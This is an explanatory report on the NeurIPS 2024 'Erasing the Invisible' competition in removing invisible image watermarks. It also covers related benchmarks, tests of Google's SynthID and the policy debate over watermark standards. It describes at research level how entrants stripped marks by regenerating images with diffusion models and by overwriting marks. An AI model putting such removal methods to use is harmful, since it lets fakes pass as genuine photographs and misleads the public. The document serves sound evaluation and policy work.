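# Stress-testing image watermarks: the NeurIPS 2024 "Erasing the Invisible" competition and the case for adversarial testing in policy

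## How invisible watermarks work and how the competition tested them

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image that people cannot see but a matching detector can read. Image owners first used these watermarks to protect their intellectual property. As AI image generators have spread, companies and researchers have also adopted them to establish provenance, meaning where an image came from, including whether AI made it. A watermark is useful for this only if it survives later changes to the image. A website may damage it accidentally by compressing an upload, and someone who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph has a strong motive to remove it.

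"Erasing the Invisible" was a 2024 competition in removing invisible watermarks from images, held as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. The organisers gave entrants watermarked images, and entrants tried to stop the detector from finding the marks while changing the pictures as little as possible. The organisers reported 2,722 submissions from 298 teams in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025).

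### Embedding and detecting a mark

The organisers modelled the contest on an earlier benchmark. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the paper on that benchmark, describes watermarking in terms of three operations. Embedding takes a message *m* and produces an image that carries it. Decoding takes an image and returns *m′*, an estimate of the message it carries. Verification compares *m′* with *m* and returns yes or no. The message can be a string of bits or a pattern of numbers, depending on the method.

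Verification needs a threshold because the decoder returns a message even for an unmarked image. Suppose the message is 100 bits long. About half the bits decoded from an unmarked photograph will match the owner's message by chance, while a marked image that someone has cropped and compressed might still have 90 matching bits. The owner has to set the threshold somewhere between the two. If the bits decoded from unmarked photographs behaved like fair coin tosses, a threshold of 66 matches would give a false positive rate (the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly reports as watermarked) of just under 0.1%.

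*WAVES* puts the same idea in a general form. Let ω be a message drawn at random and *D* a measure of the distance between two messages. Then

p = P( D(ω, m′) < D(m, m′) )

is the probability that a random message would lie closer to the decoded one than the true message does, on the assumption that the image carries no mark. A small p means that luck is a poor explanation for the match, and the verifier reports a watermark when p falls below a chosen level, 0.001 in the benchmark. The difficulty is that p depends on the kind of message and the statistical test, which differ between watermarks. For a fair comparison it is safer to run each detector on a large pile of unmarked images and put the line where the desired share of them gets through. The contest did this.

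A strict detection threshold protects people whose genuine photographs a detector might otherwise label as AI-made. But it also makes watermarks easier to remove, since an attacker only has to damage the mark enough that the match falls below the threshold.

One track of the contest used two quite different watermarking methods. The first, *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), was designed to hide web links in photographs, like an invisible QR code. It adds the watermark to a finished image, so it can mark images from any source, though it may leave faint visible traces. One neural network, the encoder, takes the image and a bit string and returns a nearly identical image containing the string. Another, the decoder, reads the string back. During training, the system distorts each image between the encoder and the decoder to imitate the damage done by printing a picture or photographing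 it on a screen, so the encoder learns to write strings that survive such damage.

Tree-Ring adds its mark at the start of image generation. It applies to diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the starting noise, so the mark shapes the picture as it forms, and no unmarked version exists for comparison. The designers defined the pattern in terms of spatial frequencies to help it survive crops, flips and rotations. To detect the mark, the owner runs generation backwards. A network converts the image into the model's compressed internal representation, and a reversed version of the diffusion process estimates the starting noise, which the owner compares with the pattern. An and colleagues found that this reversal is inexact even for images that nobody has attacked, which adds some error to detection.

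### The contest as announced and as run

The contest was far smaller than first planned. NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* announcement listed dates of 18 July to 31 October 2024 and a working set of 10,000 images. Entrants were to refine their techniques against rolling results, then submit them for a final evaluation on 50,000 images. In the actual contest, each track had 300 images, and entrants submitted altered versions of them.

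Testing on 300 images rather than 50,000 changes what a good score means, because a team can look closely at 300, while a technique for 50,000 must work without anyone looking at most of them. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners examined every image in one track by hand before choosing how to treat it. The smaller set also makes scores less precise. If the 300 images are a random sample of a watermark's output, an entry that leaves a tenth of the marks detectable has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. With 50,000 images, the margin would be under 0.3 points.

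The timetable slipped more than once. According to the contest's site, Erasing the Invisible (2024), registration and a warm-up phase opened on 31 July, and submissions opened on 16 September. Submissions closed on 7 November, two days later than planned, because of a fault on Codabench, the platform that hosted the contest. The Erasing the Invisible practice kit used different images, watermarks and models from the real contest, so entrants could learn how the scoring worked without learning about the contest's watermarks. Twelve of the nineteen organisers were at the University of Maryland, with others at Yale, Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California's Berkeley and San Diego campuses.

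The competition had two tracks, and a team could enter both. In the black-box track, entrants received images but no information about how they had been watermarked. The organisers chose this setup because companies commonly keep their methods confidential, according to the Erasing the Invisible page about the tracks. In the beige-box track, each image came with a label naming its watermarking method. Half of the 300 images carried a modified StegaStamp mark and half a variant of Tree-Ring. According to Shamshad and colleagues, entrants knew the algorithm but lacked its parameters and the model that had generated the images. Knowing the name of a public method still helps a good deal, because a team can read the original research and practise on images it has watermarked itself.

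The contest's first announcement and final rules both list only black-box and beige-box tracks. Descriptions of the contest sometimes wrongly include a white-box setting, in which the attacker has full access to the watermarking system. Because the contest had no such setting, its results cannot show how these watermarks hold up once a detector or its secret key has leaked. The rules also forbade entrants to exploit a leak of the underlying model.

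Shamshad and colleagues could have their work scored up to five times a day, or up to 265 times over the 53-day submission phase. Few teams can have come near that, as the average was about nine submissions per team. Even so, the arrangement allowed for an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the particular watermark and to earlier results.

The prize pool reached $7,000 after two increases. About $5,100 went to the black-box track, including $3,200 for first place, and $1,900 to the beige-box track. To be eligible, leading teams had to give the organisers their methods and code for checking, and employees of the University System of Maryland could not win money. Human judges then picked the winners. According to the Erasing the Invisible rules, this guarded against "hacks on quality metrics", meaning images altered to score well on the metrics that would look wrong to a person.

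### How the scoring worked

Each entry received a detection score, which the organisers called A, and a quality score, Q. Lower is better for the attacker on both.

The detection score is the share of attacked images that the detector still recognises as watermarked (the true positive rate) when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images (the false positive rate). To set the threshold for each method, the organisers decoded 10,000 unmarked images and measured how far each result was from the known messages. Only about ten of those images are wrongly flagged at the 0.1% rate, so the exact threshold depends on a few unusual images.

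The 0.1% false-positive rate is strict for the field, where several earlier studies of watermark removal allowed 1%. *WAVES* justifies the choice by the harm of labelling an unmarked image as marked. On a platform that checks a million genuine photographs a day, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand wrong labels a day, and 1% would mean ten thousand. But the strict threshold also makes attacks look more successful, because an image counts as clean once its match falls below the threshold, even if a more lenient detector would still have caught it.

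The quality score measures how much the attack changed the images. It combines eight metrics, since no single one captures everything a viewer might notice. Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025), who took part in the contest, give the weights in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*.

| Measure | What it captures | Weight in Q |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel-by-pixel error, in decibels | −0.00222 |
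| SSIM | Similarity of local structure | −0.113 |
| NMI | Statistical dependence between the pixel values of two images | −0.0988 |
| FID | Distance between two whole sets of images | +0.00153 |
| CLIP-FID | The same, using features from another neural network | +0.00507 |
| LPIPS | Difference as a network trained to approximate human perception measures it | +0.341 |
| Δ Aesthetics | Change in a predicted aesthetic rating | +0.0450 |
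| Δ Artifacts | Change in a predicted rating of visible flaws | −0.144 |

The minus signs on the first three measures are there because higher values mean a closer match. The weights are hard to compare by eye, as the measures run on different scales. Shamshad and colleagues published measurements of their StegaStamp images before and after they repaired the pictures' quality, and these give a feel for the proportions. The repair raised PSNR by about 6 decibels, which lowers Q by 0.014. The improvement in LPIPS was worth 0.063 and that in FID 0.084. Changes that alter many pixels without looking different therefore cost an entrant little. (The formula as printed probably omits a constant. The winners' six published measurements for the repaired images add up to about −0.10 under it, while the Q scores on the leaderboard are positive. The weights are a better guide to relative influence than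 to absolute scores.)

The total combines the two scores:

total = √(A² + Q²)

On a chart with A on one axis and Q on the other, this total is the straight-line distance from the corner where both are zero, which represents a perfect attack. An entry that removes every mark but lowers image quality, with A = 0 and Q = 0.15, has a total of 0.15. An entry that does less damage to the images but leaves a tenth of the marks detectable, with A = 0.10 and Q = 0.10, has a total of √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.141. The second entry ranks higher, although the marks in 30 of its 300 images would still be detected.

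Squaring produces this effect. When A is close to zero, its square is tiny, so a few surviving marks barely change the total. If an entrant with Q = 0.15 lets A rise from 0 to 0.03, or nine images out of 300, the total rises from 0.150 to 0.153. A small gain in quality more than offsets that. The winning team made this trade-off in the beige-box track. Its first version scored 0.023 for detection and 0.192 for quality, for a total of 0.193. After the repair work, the detection score worsened to 0.037 (11 surviving marks, up from 7), but quality improved to 0.153 and the total to 0.157.

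The formula rewards a balance between removal and fidelity, but once most marks are gone, it rewards fidelity almost alone. An attacker outside the contest may have different priorities. Someone spreading a single fake news photograph needs that one image to pass, so a good average over 300 images is no use to them. Viewers will never see the original, so a shift in colour that lowers the contest score may not matter in practice. The entry with A = 0 is the better attack for this person. A spammer who posts thousands of pictures and can tolerate losing a tenth of them might prefer the other entry.

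Real attackers could also have less or more access to the detector than contestants did. If a company keeps its detector private, an attacker gets no scores and has to guess whether the watermark is gone. If the company offers a public checking tool, the attacker may get far more than five answers a day, and one for each image. The contest also did not score forgery, in which an attacker makes a detector find a watermark in an image that its owner never marked. Forgery could discredit a genuine photograph by getting it labelled as AI-made.

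## What the competition found

Ding and colleagues report that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images on average, as judged by the detector, while keeping high visual quality. This figure doesn't show how a typical team among the 298 performed.

Shamshad and colleagues at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates won both tracks. Their paper gives the top three scores in each. Multiplying a detection score by 300 converts it to a number of images.

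| Track | Team | Detection score | Images still detected | Quality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | MBZUAI | 0.043 | 13 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | Sharif | 0.063 | 19 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Black-box | UFL | 0.087 | 26 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | MBZUAI | 0.037 | 11 | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | Sony | 0.050 | 15 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | Sharif | 0.127 | 38 | 0.222 | 0.256 |

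Sources differ on who placed third in the black-box track. The winners' table lists UFL, but *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*, a news article from TRAILS, an AI research institute at the University of Maryland, lists Sony. The human judging may explain the difference.

According to TRAILS, the competition included eight watermarking pipelines, from older basic methods to the state of the art, and most did not withstand the top teams' attacks. The successful teams slightly redrew each image, mostly with image-generating neural networks, and adapted their method to the watermark.

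The overall scores could hide a watermark that survived much better than the others. In the beige-box track, any such difference must be small. The winners left 11 marks across StegaStamp and Tree-Ring combined. Even if all 11 were of the same kind, the winners would have removed it from 139 of its 150 images, or 93%. The black-box track mixed a wider variety of watermarks, so its average of 4.3% could conceal one that did much better than the rest.

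### How firm the rankings are

The winners' black-box attack left 13 of the 300 watermarks intact and the runner-up's left 19, which is a narrow lead. If the 300 images are a random sample of what these watermarks produce, the share of marks that would survive plausibly lies between 2.5% and 7.3% for the winners' attack and between 4.1% and 9.7% for the runner-up's (95% confidence intervals). The gap between the teams is 2 percentage points, with an interval from −1.6 to +5.6, so the runner-up might remove just as many marks, or more, on fresh images.

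That calculation treats the two entries as independent, although both teams attacked the same images. A more sensitive test would use only the images where one team succeeded and the other failed. Even then, the winners' lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all 13 watermarks that survived their attack had also survived the runner-up's.

The evidence for the winners' lead over third place is stronger. UFL left 26 watermarks, twice as many as the winners, and the interval for that difference runs from 0.4 to 8.3 percentage points. In the beige-box track, the winners' 11 and Sony's 15 are too close to separate the two teams, while Sharif's 38 is clearly worse. Shamshad and colleagues put their lead over the runners-up in detection at 31.7% in the black-box track and 26% in the beige-box track, which correspond to differences of six and four images.

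Picture quality decided the rankings. If Sharif had removed every mark in the black-box track, its total would have fallen only to its quality score, 0.158, which is still worse than the winners' 0.143. Every other second- and third-place team in the table would also have stayed behind the winners in its track, even with perfect removal. The rankings therefore show which teams damaged the pictures least, among teams that had all removed most of the marks, and are only weak evidence of which team was best at removal.

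The winning detection scores probably also make the attacks look slightly more effective than they are. Teams could adjust their attacks after seeing how earlier versions scored on the same 300 images, and the winner was the best of many attempts. Some of that advantage would disappear on new images. The confidence intervals don't account for this because they assume the attack was fixed in advance.

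Serzhenko and colleagues, who finished fifth, report a detection score of 0 and a quality score of 0.130 on 150 images watermarked with StegaStamp. The contest's formula would turn these into a total of 0.130, better than the 0.157 that won the beige-box track, but the two totals aren't comparable because the first omits the Tree-Ring half of the track. If the detector still found every Tree-Ring mark, the detection score over all 300 images would be 0.5.

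The quality score does not carry over either, because Tree-Ring images may need different changes from StegaStamp images, and the two measures that compare whole sets of pictures also depend on the size of the set. The result does support a narrower claim about StegaStamp. Its watermark survived in none of the 150 images, so its true survival rate against this attack is probably below about 2%, again assuming that the images are a fair sample.

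Serzhenko and colleagues report placing fifth of 65 participants, whereas the organisers counted 298 teams. The lower figure may cover only one track's ranking.

### Whether secrecy protected the watermarks

The results suggest that hiding the watermarking method is not a strong defence. The winners did about equally well in both tracks. They left 13 watermarks intact in the black-box track, where they did not know the methods, and 11 in the beige-box track, where they did, a difference well within chance. Their quality score was better in the black-box track. Sharif did better without knowing the methods, leaving 19 watermarks intact in the black-box track and 38 in the beige-box track.

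Knowing the method cannot have made the task harder, because a team can always ignore that information. The tracks must have differed in some other way. They used different images and watermarks, and the black-box track offered more prize money, which may have drawn more effort. These differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of secrecy from the scores. A better test would give two groups of teams the same watermarked images and tell only one group how the watermarks were made.

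The winning team inspected the 300 black-box images and found telltale patterns in 198 of them, either in the picture itself or in its frequency spectrum, which separates coarse detail from fine. For all 198, the team reused or adapted treatments it had developed for the beige-box track. The team could choose an attack from the images alone, so keeping a watermarking method secret offers little protection if its output resembles that of a published method.

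The other 102 images showed no visible pattern and lost the most quality. Shamshad and colleagues attribute this to the heavier changes they had to make. A watermark with no visible pattern may therefore make removal more damaging to the image, even if it does not prevent it. The evidence is only suggestive, since the watermarks in this group may also have been stronger in other ways.

MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* (2026) describes RAVEN, a later attack from the same university that works without knowledge of the watermarking method or access to the detector. Its developers tested it on 15 watermarking schemes. For marks built into the generation process, as Tree-Ring's are, average detection fell from nearly 100% to about 2%. This is more direct evidence against relying on secrecy than the contest provides, because contestants received scores from the detector.

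Attacks on text watermarks also seem to transfer from one watermark to another. MBZUAI's *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* covers experiments by Nils Lukas, a member of the winning team, and Toluwani Aremu. An attack they had trained against one text watermark worked about as well against another. Text and image watermarks work differently, so this does not show that image attacks transfer equally well.

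### What did not work

Many attempts failed, including the simplest ones. In *My submission to the ETI Challenge*, Suri describes an entry to both tracks that did not reach the top places. Suri tried many kinds of compression, added noise, and combinations of the two, but most of the watermarks survived. Suri had not expected them to be so robust. Ordinary handling online involves similar changes, so the watermarks served part of their purpose. Saving a picture at lower quality, for example, would probably not have removed them.

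Some of the methods the winning team tried failed. Regenerating images using their outlines and written descriptions as a guide produced coherent pictures that largely kept their watermarks. Shamshad and colleagues suggest that keeping the new pictures so close to the originals also preserved the signal. Attempts to confuse the detector with small, calculated disturbances did little, including one approach taken from the *WAVES* benchmark. Changing colours, filtering out parts of the frequency spectrum, and removing noise before sharpening the image all reduced quality and left traces of the mark.

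Other attacks removed watermarks but degraded the images. Passing an image repeatedly through a diffusion model removed most traces of the watermark, along with fine detail and texture. Rebuilding each image with an untrained neural network also removed most watermarks, but it was slow and left the images too smooth, with altered colours.

These failures show that the contest's watermarks limited attackers, who could not apply just any strong edit and expect a clean, attractive picture. But the reports are less precise than the leaderboard, because the winners illustrate their failed methods with sample images and give no detection scores for them. A team under a deadline may also drop an idea too early, so a method that failed for one team in the autumn of 2024 could work for another with more time or a better image generator.

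### The contest as evidence about real use

The contest's firmest result is that motivated teams, given several weeks and regular scores, could remove most of these particular marks without badly damaging the pictures. One team that removes nearly all the marks is enough to show that removal is possible, whereas no number of failed attempts could show that it is impossible.

The competition did not measure how often people would remove watermarks in practice. The contestants had volunteered to remove them, and many were presumably machine learning specialists. Most people who share AI-generated images may have no reason to try. A survey of images in circulation could estimate how many have lost their watermarks.

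The contest gives some idea of how much effort it takes to remove a watermark. The winners trained their main StegaStamp removal model in under two hours on a single graphics card. Most of the effort was skilled labour: inspecting images, trying approaches that failed and tuning those that worked. Once a team has published its method, later attackers can skip some of that work, though they may not match its results at once. Sawant, Bartakke and colleagues, students at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the winning approach without access to the official test and reduced Tree-Ring detection only to about 16%, while the winners' rate on that half of the track cannot have exceeded 7%. The labour seems to be shrinking, since RAVEN takes about six seconds per image and needs no tailoring to the watermark.

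Real attackers may also get several chances with each image. Suri notes that an attacker can try again if a platform's filter rejects an upload, and so might care more about image quality than about the removal rate. Repeated attempts would help more if watermarks survive by chance than if certain images consistently resist removal, and the leaderboard totals do not distinguish between these cases.

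The results also do not extend to watermarks that were not in the contest. A company's private system might be stronger or weaker than the eight pipelines. The contest did not test forgery either, and a low removal score does not show that a watermark resists it. A watermark could resist one attack but not the other, because an attacker only has to damage the signal to remove a mark, but has to write a signal that the detector will accept to forge one.

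## What fixed benchmarks and tests of deployed watermarks add

The contestants attacked a small number of watermarks and could change their approach as they went. In a fixed benchmark, researchers choose a list of image changes in advance and apply it to every watermark. *WAVES*, the contest's forerunner, was such a benchmark. It had 20 attacks but evaluated only three watermarks, as Abud, Yakushev and colleagues note in *WARP* (2026), which presents a much larger benchmark.

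### WARP

Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks. Twenty-six of the watermarks, such as StegaStamp, are post-hoc, meaning they are added to a finished image. The other six, such as Tree-Ring, are built into the generation process. Some attacks are ordinary distortions such as compression and cropping. Others redraw the image with a generative model, clean it with techniques for removing hidden disturbances, or use methods aimed specifically at watermarks. The main tests used 1,000 images from each of two collections and produced more than 2.8 million altered images.

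No watermark survived every attack. Many recent ones tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but rotation defeated many that were otherwise robust. Redrawing did the most damage, especially to post-hoc marks, because newly generated content replaces most of the signal. Two built-in watermarks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived redrawing much better, and Abud and colleagues recommend built-in marks wherever the image generator allows them. StegaStamp was the most robust post-hoc watermark overall, but it changed the image more visibly.

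The benchmark also covers overwriting, where someone adds a second watermark on top of the first. Most watermarks survived fairly well when the second came from a different method. A second watermark from the same method usually wiped out the first, unless the method used a secret key and the two keys differed.

WARP's scores depend on a detection threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 0.01%, ten times stricter than the contest's. Abud and colleagues set their thresholds by assuming that bits decoded from unmarked images would behave like fair coin tosses, whereas the contest's organisers measured theirs on unmarked images. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn in the Google DeepMind paper *SynthID-Image* that real bits usually don't behave this way. The true rate may therefore differ from 0.01%, and by a different amount for each watermark, which would favour some watermarks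 in the ranking.

### The JPEG Trust challenge

In 2026 the organisers of JPEG Trust, an international standards project on the authenticity of media, ran a challenge that reversed the contest's roles. Entrants submitted watermarks, and the organisers supplied the attacks. Each entry had to hide a random 100-bit message in an image and read it back from an altered copy without access to the original. The attacks came in four classes:

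- eight signal-processing changes, such as noise, blur and brightness adjustment
- five geometric changes, such as rotation and cropping
- five kinds of compression, including newer formats such as JPEG XL and JPEG AI
- manipulation of the picture with generative AI

The measure of robustness was the bit error rate, the share of the message's bits that are decoded incorrectly. A rate of 0 means perfect recovery, and a rate of about 0.5 means decoding is no better than chance.

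This is finer than the contest's yes-or-no measure, but an average doesn't show how errors are spread across images. Suppose a detector needs 66 of the 100 bits to match, and two watermarks both have an average error rate of 0.25. If the first has 25 wrong bits in every image, the detector still finds every mark. If the second has no errors in half the images and an error rate of 0.5 in the rest, the detector misses about half the marks. The published criteria also include no test for false positives.

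Entrants received both the test images and the attack code, so they could tune a watermark to either. The challenge closed on 15 April, and the top three were due to be announced on 30 April. To choose them, the organisers planned to retest the best entries (the top tenth, or the top ten if that was more) on images that entrants had never seen. The 2024 contest had no such safeguard against tuning to the test images. But the retest changes only the images, so a watermark trained against the known attacks could still do badly against others.

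### What a preset list can miss

A preset list of changes makes results comparable, because every watermark is tested against the same changes at the same strengths and anyone can rerun the test. The contest lacked this, so a low detection score there could mean that the watermark was weak or that the team was unusually good.

The cost is that a benchmark can only overestimate how well a watermark resists its best attacker. Let *s(a)* be the share of marks still detected after attack *a*. Let *L* be the benchmark's list and *A* the set of all attacks that leave the picture usable. If everything on the list belongs to *A*, then

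lowest *s(a)* in *A* ≤ lowest *s(a)* in *L* ≤ average *s(a)* over *L*

An adaptive attacker looks for the attack that a watermark resists least, while benchmark rankings often use the average across attacks. A watermark that survives 33 of 34 attacks perfectly and always fails against the other averages 97%, but an attacker who finds that one attack can remove the watermark every time. The contest's scores can also overestimate resistance, since a better attack may exist than any team found, but 298 teams with regular feedback had a good chance of getting closer to the minimum.

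The evidence on built-in watermarks shows how much this can matter. WARP favours them because they survived the redrawing methods on its list. But RAVEN, the later attack from the winning team's university, removed almost all the built-in marks in its developers' tests. The two tests may have used different watermarks, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, surviving several kinds of redrawing is poor evidence that a mark will survive a new one.

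Researchers haven't agreed on which edits a benchmark should include, even everyday ones. Gowal and colleagues note that *WAVES* left out several types of image noise. They also criticise benchmarks that test each change at a single, severe strength, because neural networks are sometimes more vulnerable to a small rotation than to a quarter turn. Researchers can add attacks to a benchmark, but only after someone has discovered them. Abud and colleagues already cite a finding about Tree-Ring by Shamshad and colleagues, the contest's winners.

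### Routine edits in four media

Some watermarks fail without any attacker. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five samples each of text, audio, images and video and made two routine edits to each. The edits were paraphrasing and summarising for text, compression and added noise for images, and changed playback speed and added noise for audio and video.

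| Media | Unedited samples detected | Edited samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 |
| Images and video | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Before any edits, samples with the text watermark, a version of Google's SynthID, scored between 0.505 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so even a small drop was enough to lose the mark. All five audio clips started with a perfect score of 1.00, but changing their speed reduced every score almost to zero.

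The image and video marks were Meta's PixelSeal and VideoSeal. Nemecek and colleagues set a threshold with a false positive rate of about 1%, looser than the contest's 0.1%. The stricter rate would not have changed the count of 19 survivors, because on the same statistical assumptions it would put the threshold at about 0.60, and the lowest score among them was 0.613.

These figures are rough because the test used only five originals per medium. The test also involved no determined attacker, so the 19 out of 20 is evidence only about compression, noise and playback speed. Within those limits, the figures are a reason not to treat "watermarking" as one technology, because the results for images don't carry over to sound or text.

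### SynthID in commercial use

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for AI-generated images, video, audio and text. The image version is post-hoc and, like StegaStamp, uses a pair of neural networks. Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). Google's figure had passed 180 billion by October 2026 (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

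That month Google opened its detector website to the public worldwide, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site can read marks from services run by Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Apple is due to follow, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Images from other companies' generators may carry no SynthID mark. Finding no mark therefore does not prove that a person made the image, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

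Even images from a participating company may lack the watermark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found SynthID in 36 of 200 images (18%) that people had made with the company's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X. It found SynthID in none of the images made without AI. The low detection rate is weak evidence about robustness, because most of the GPT-Image-2 images had probably never carried the watermark. Marked images began to appear only on 25 April 2026, during OpenAI's rollout.

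### What Google DeepMind has published

Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one, copy the watermarking model or extract its secret keys. The difficulty depends on what attackers have to work with, such as how many times they can query the detector, or whether they have pairs of images from before and after marking, or the model itself. The team considers perfect security impossible and aims to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale for anyone without inside access. It looked for weaknesses through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and added the relevant attacks to its internal tests.

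The published results cover much milder conditions. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 everyday changes to 10,000 photographs and set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%. With each change at its most severe setting, the detector found 99.72% of the SynthID marks, against 83.37% for the next-best watermark. Combinations of changes were the hardest category, at 98.06%. These scores are excellent for ordinary handling, but the "worst" case is an average over preset edits, and the paper gives no comparable figures for the red-team attacks. The scores also belong to SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, so they don't directly measure the version in Google's own products.

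In the same paper, human raters looked for flaws in watermarked images, and their judgments correlated only weakly with automated measures, including PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID. The contest's quality score included all four. The raters were judging the effects of watermarking rather than of attempts to remove watermarks, but the result supports the organisers' decision to have people review the leading entries.

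Gowal and colleagues consider SynthID safest when a company keeps it in-house. Outside companies that use it can produce pairs of marked and unmarked images, which make attacks easier. Google can update the detector at any time, but it cannot replace the mark in images already in circulation, so billions of older images would keep any weakness that only a new mark could fix.

### What outsiders have measured

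The most direct outside test of removal is in *MarkNull* (2026), which claims to be the first study of a commercial image watermark's resistance to removal attacks. The researchers tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3. It withstood one of the weaker attacks but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few to estimate a precise rate but enough to show a large failure. If an attack removed all 20 marks, the true survival rate would probably be below 14%.

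A bigger problem is that the researchers checked the result by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, because SynthID's detection code is not public. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) checked one image three times through Gemini and received contradictory answers. In July Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking organisation, found that Gemini could mix up SynthID results within a single chat. In one case it reported no watermark in a marked video after first examining an unmarked image. An error like that would look like a successful removal. Such errors probably don't explain the whole *MarkNull* result, since Gemini still found the marks after the weaker attack, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

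False positives also matter. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Five cases are too few to establish a false positive rate, and an AI feature might have edited some of the images without the poster realising. But the cases do show that the detector could wrongly label a genuine photograph of public interest.

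In one clear success, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in a widely shared fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The mark had survived screenshots. This is good evidence that SynthID can work outside the laboratory, but such cases make the news because the mark survived, and fakes that have lost their marks are harder to count.

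### How detector access affects the evidence

In June 2025 the detector was open only to early testers on a waitlist (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025, *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*). The public version still bars bulk queries, which is sensible because an attacker who can run thousands of altered images through the detector can learn which changes weaken the mark. Gowal and colleagues list query limits among their defences.

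The same limits obstruct independent testing, and they may hinder an honest tester more than a small-scale attacker. Someone passing off one fake picture might need only a few answers from the detector, while a researcher would need to test about 3,000 unmarked images without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. The limits are more effective against people who want to remove marks in large numbers or train their own copy of the detector, which is the threat DeepMind emphasises.

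### Where the evidence agrees and differs

The contest, the benchmarks and the tests of SynthID all suggest that good image watermarks survive ordinary handling. Suri's compressed and noisy contest entries kept most of their marks. Recent watermarks held up similarly in WARP, as did SynthID-O in DeepMind's tests. In both the contest and WARP, redrawing a picture with a generative model was a far greater threat to the watermark than filtering it.

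They differ on how good a particular watermark is. StegaStamp appeared in the contest, in WARP and in DeepMind's comparison, with very different results.

| Test | Result for StegaStamp |
|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, compression and other losses of quality | 100% detected |
| Gowal and colleagues, all 30 changes at their most severe | About 67% detected, fifth of eight watermarks |
| Gowal and colleagues, spatial changes at their most severe | About 15% detected |
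| Abud and colleagues, average over all attacks | Most robust of 26 post-hoc watermarks |
| Serzhenko and colleagues' contest attack | None of 150 marks detected |

The contest used a modified StegaStamp, so the last row is not exactly comparable to the others. But the same basic design can rank first or fifth depending on which image changes are tested, and no one would expect from either rank that a single team could remove every mark.

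For SynthID, by contrast, the evidence is better on everyday edits than on deliberate removal. It performed strongly against everyday edits in a test on 10,000 photographs, but the evidence on deliberate removal in *MarkNull* comes from 20 images and a chatbot's answers.

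## Should policymakers wait for adversarial testing?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark the output of new AI image generators so that software can recognise it. Yet, as the tests of SynthID show, little public evidence exists on how well commercial watermarks resist deliberate removal. Some researchers think the law requires more than the technology can yet do. The strictest version of this view is that lawmakers should not rely on a watermark until independent attackers have tried to break it.

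### The argument and who makes it

The argument starts from the wording of two laws. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", also as far as is technically feasible.

Nemecek and colleagues object that neither law defines how much damage a mark must survive. They accept that laws usually leave such numbers to later standards. The US Clean Air Act, for example, directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits rather than setting them itself. Nobody has yet written such a standard for watermarks.

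A standard would also have to specify what a watermark must withstand. Nemecek and colleagues distinguish routine editing, deliberate attacks by someone with limited resources, and attacks by someone with no limits. Which of these a standard chooses can determine whether a watermark passes. In Google DeepMind's tests, StegaStamp survived compression every time, but one contest team removed it from all 150 of its images.

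A company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not outsiders can check it. A strong, auditable system costs money, and users may leave for a competitor that doesn't use watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that companies will tend to do the minimum, and that without shared tests they can deploy weak watermarks while claiming to comply. This is plausible, but the argument rests on companies' motives, and they do not document a company that misreported its results. DeepMind published figures for everyday edits but none for its red-team attacks. That fits the argument, but DeepMind not wanting to help attackers would explain it equally well.

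Nemecek and colleagues want independent testing, with certification before companies use watermarks in sensitive areas such as elections. Their basic certificate would only require a watermark to survive routine edits, and resistance to attackers would be certified separately, at a higher level. So they don't argue that attackers must test every watermark first.

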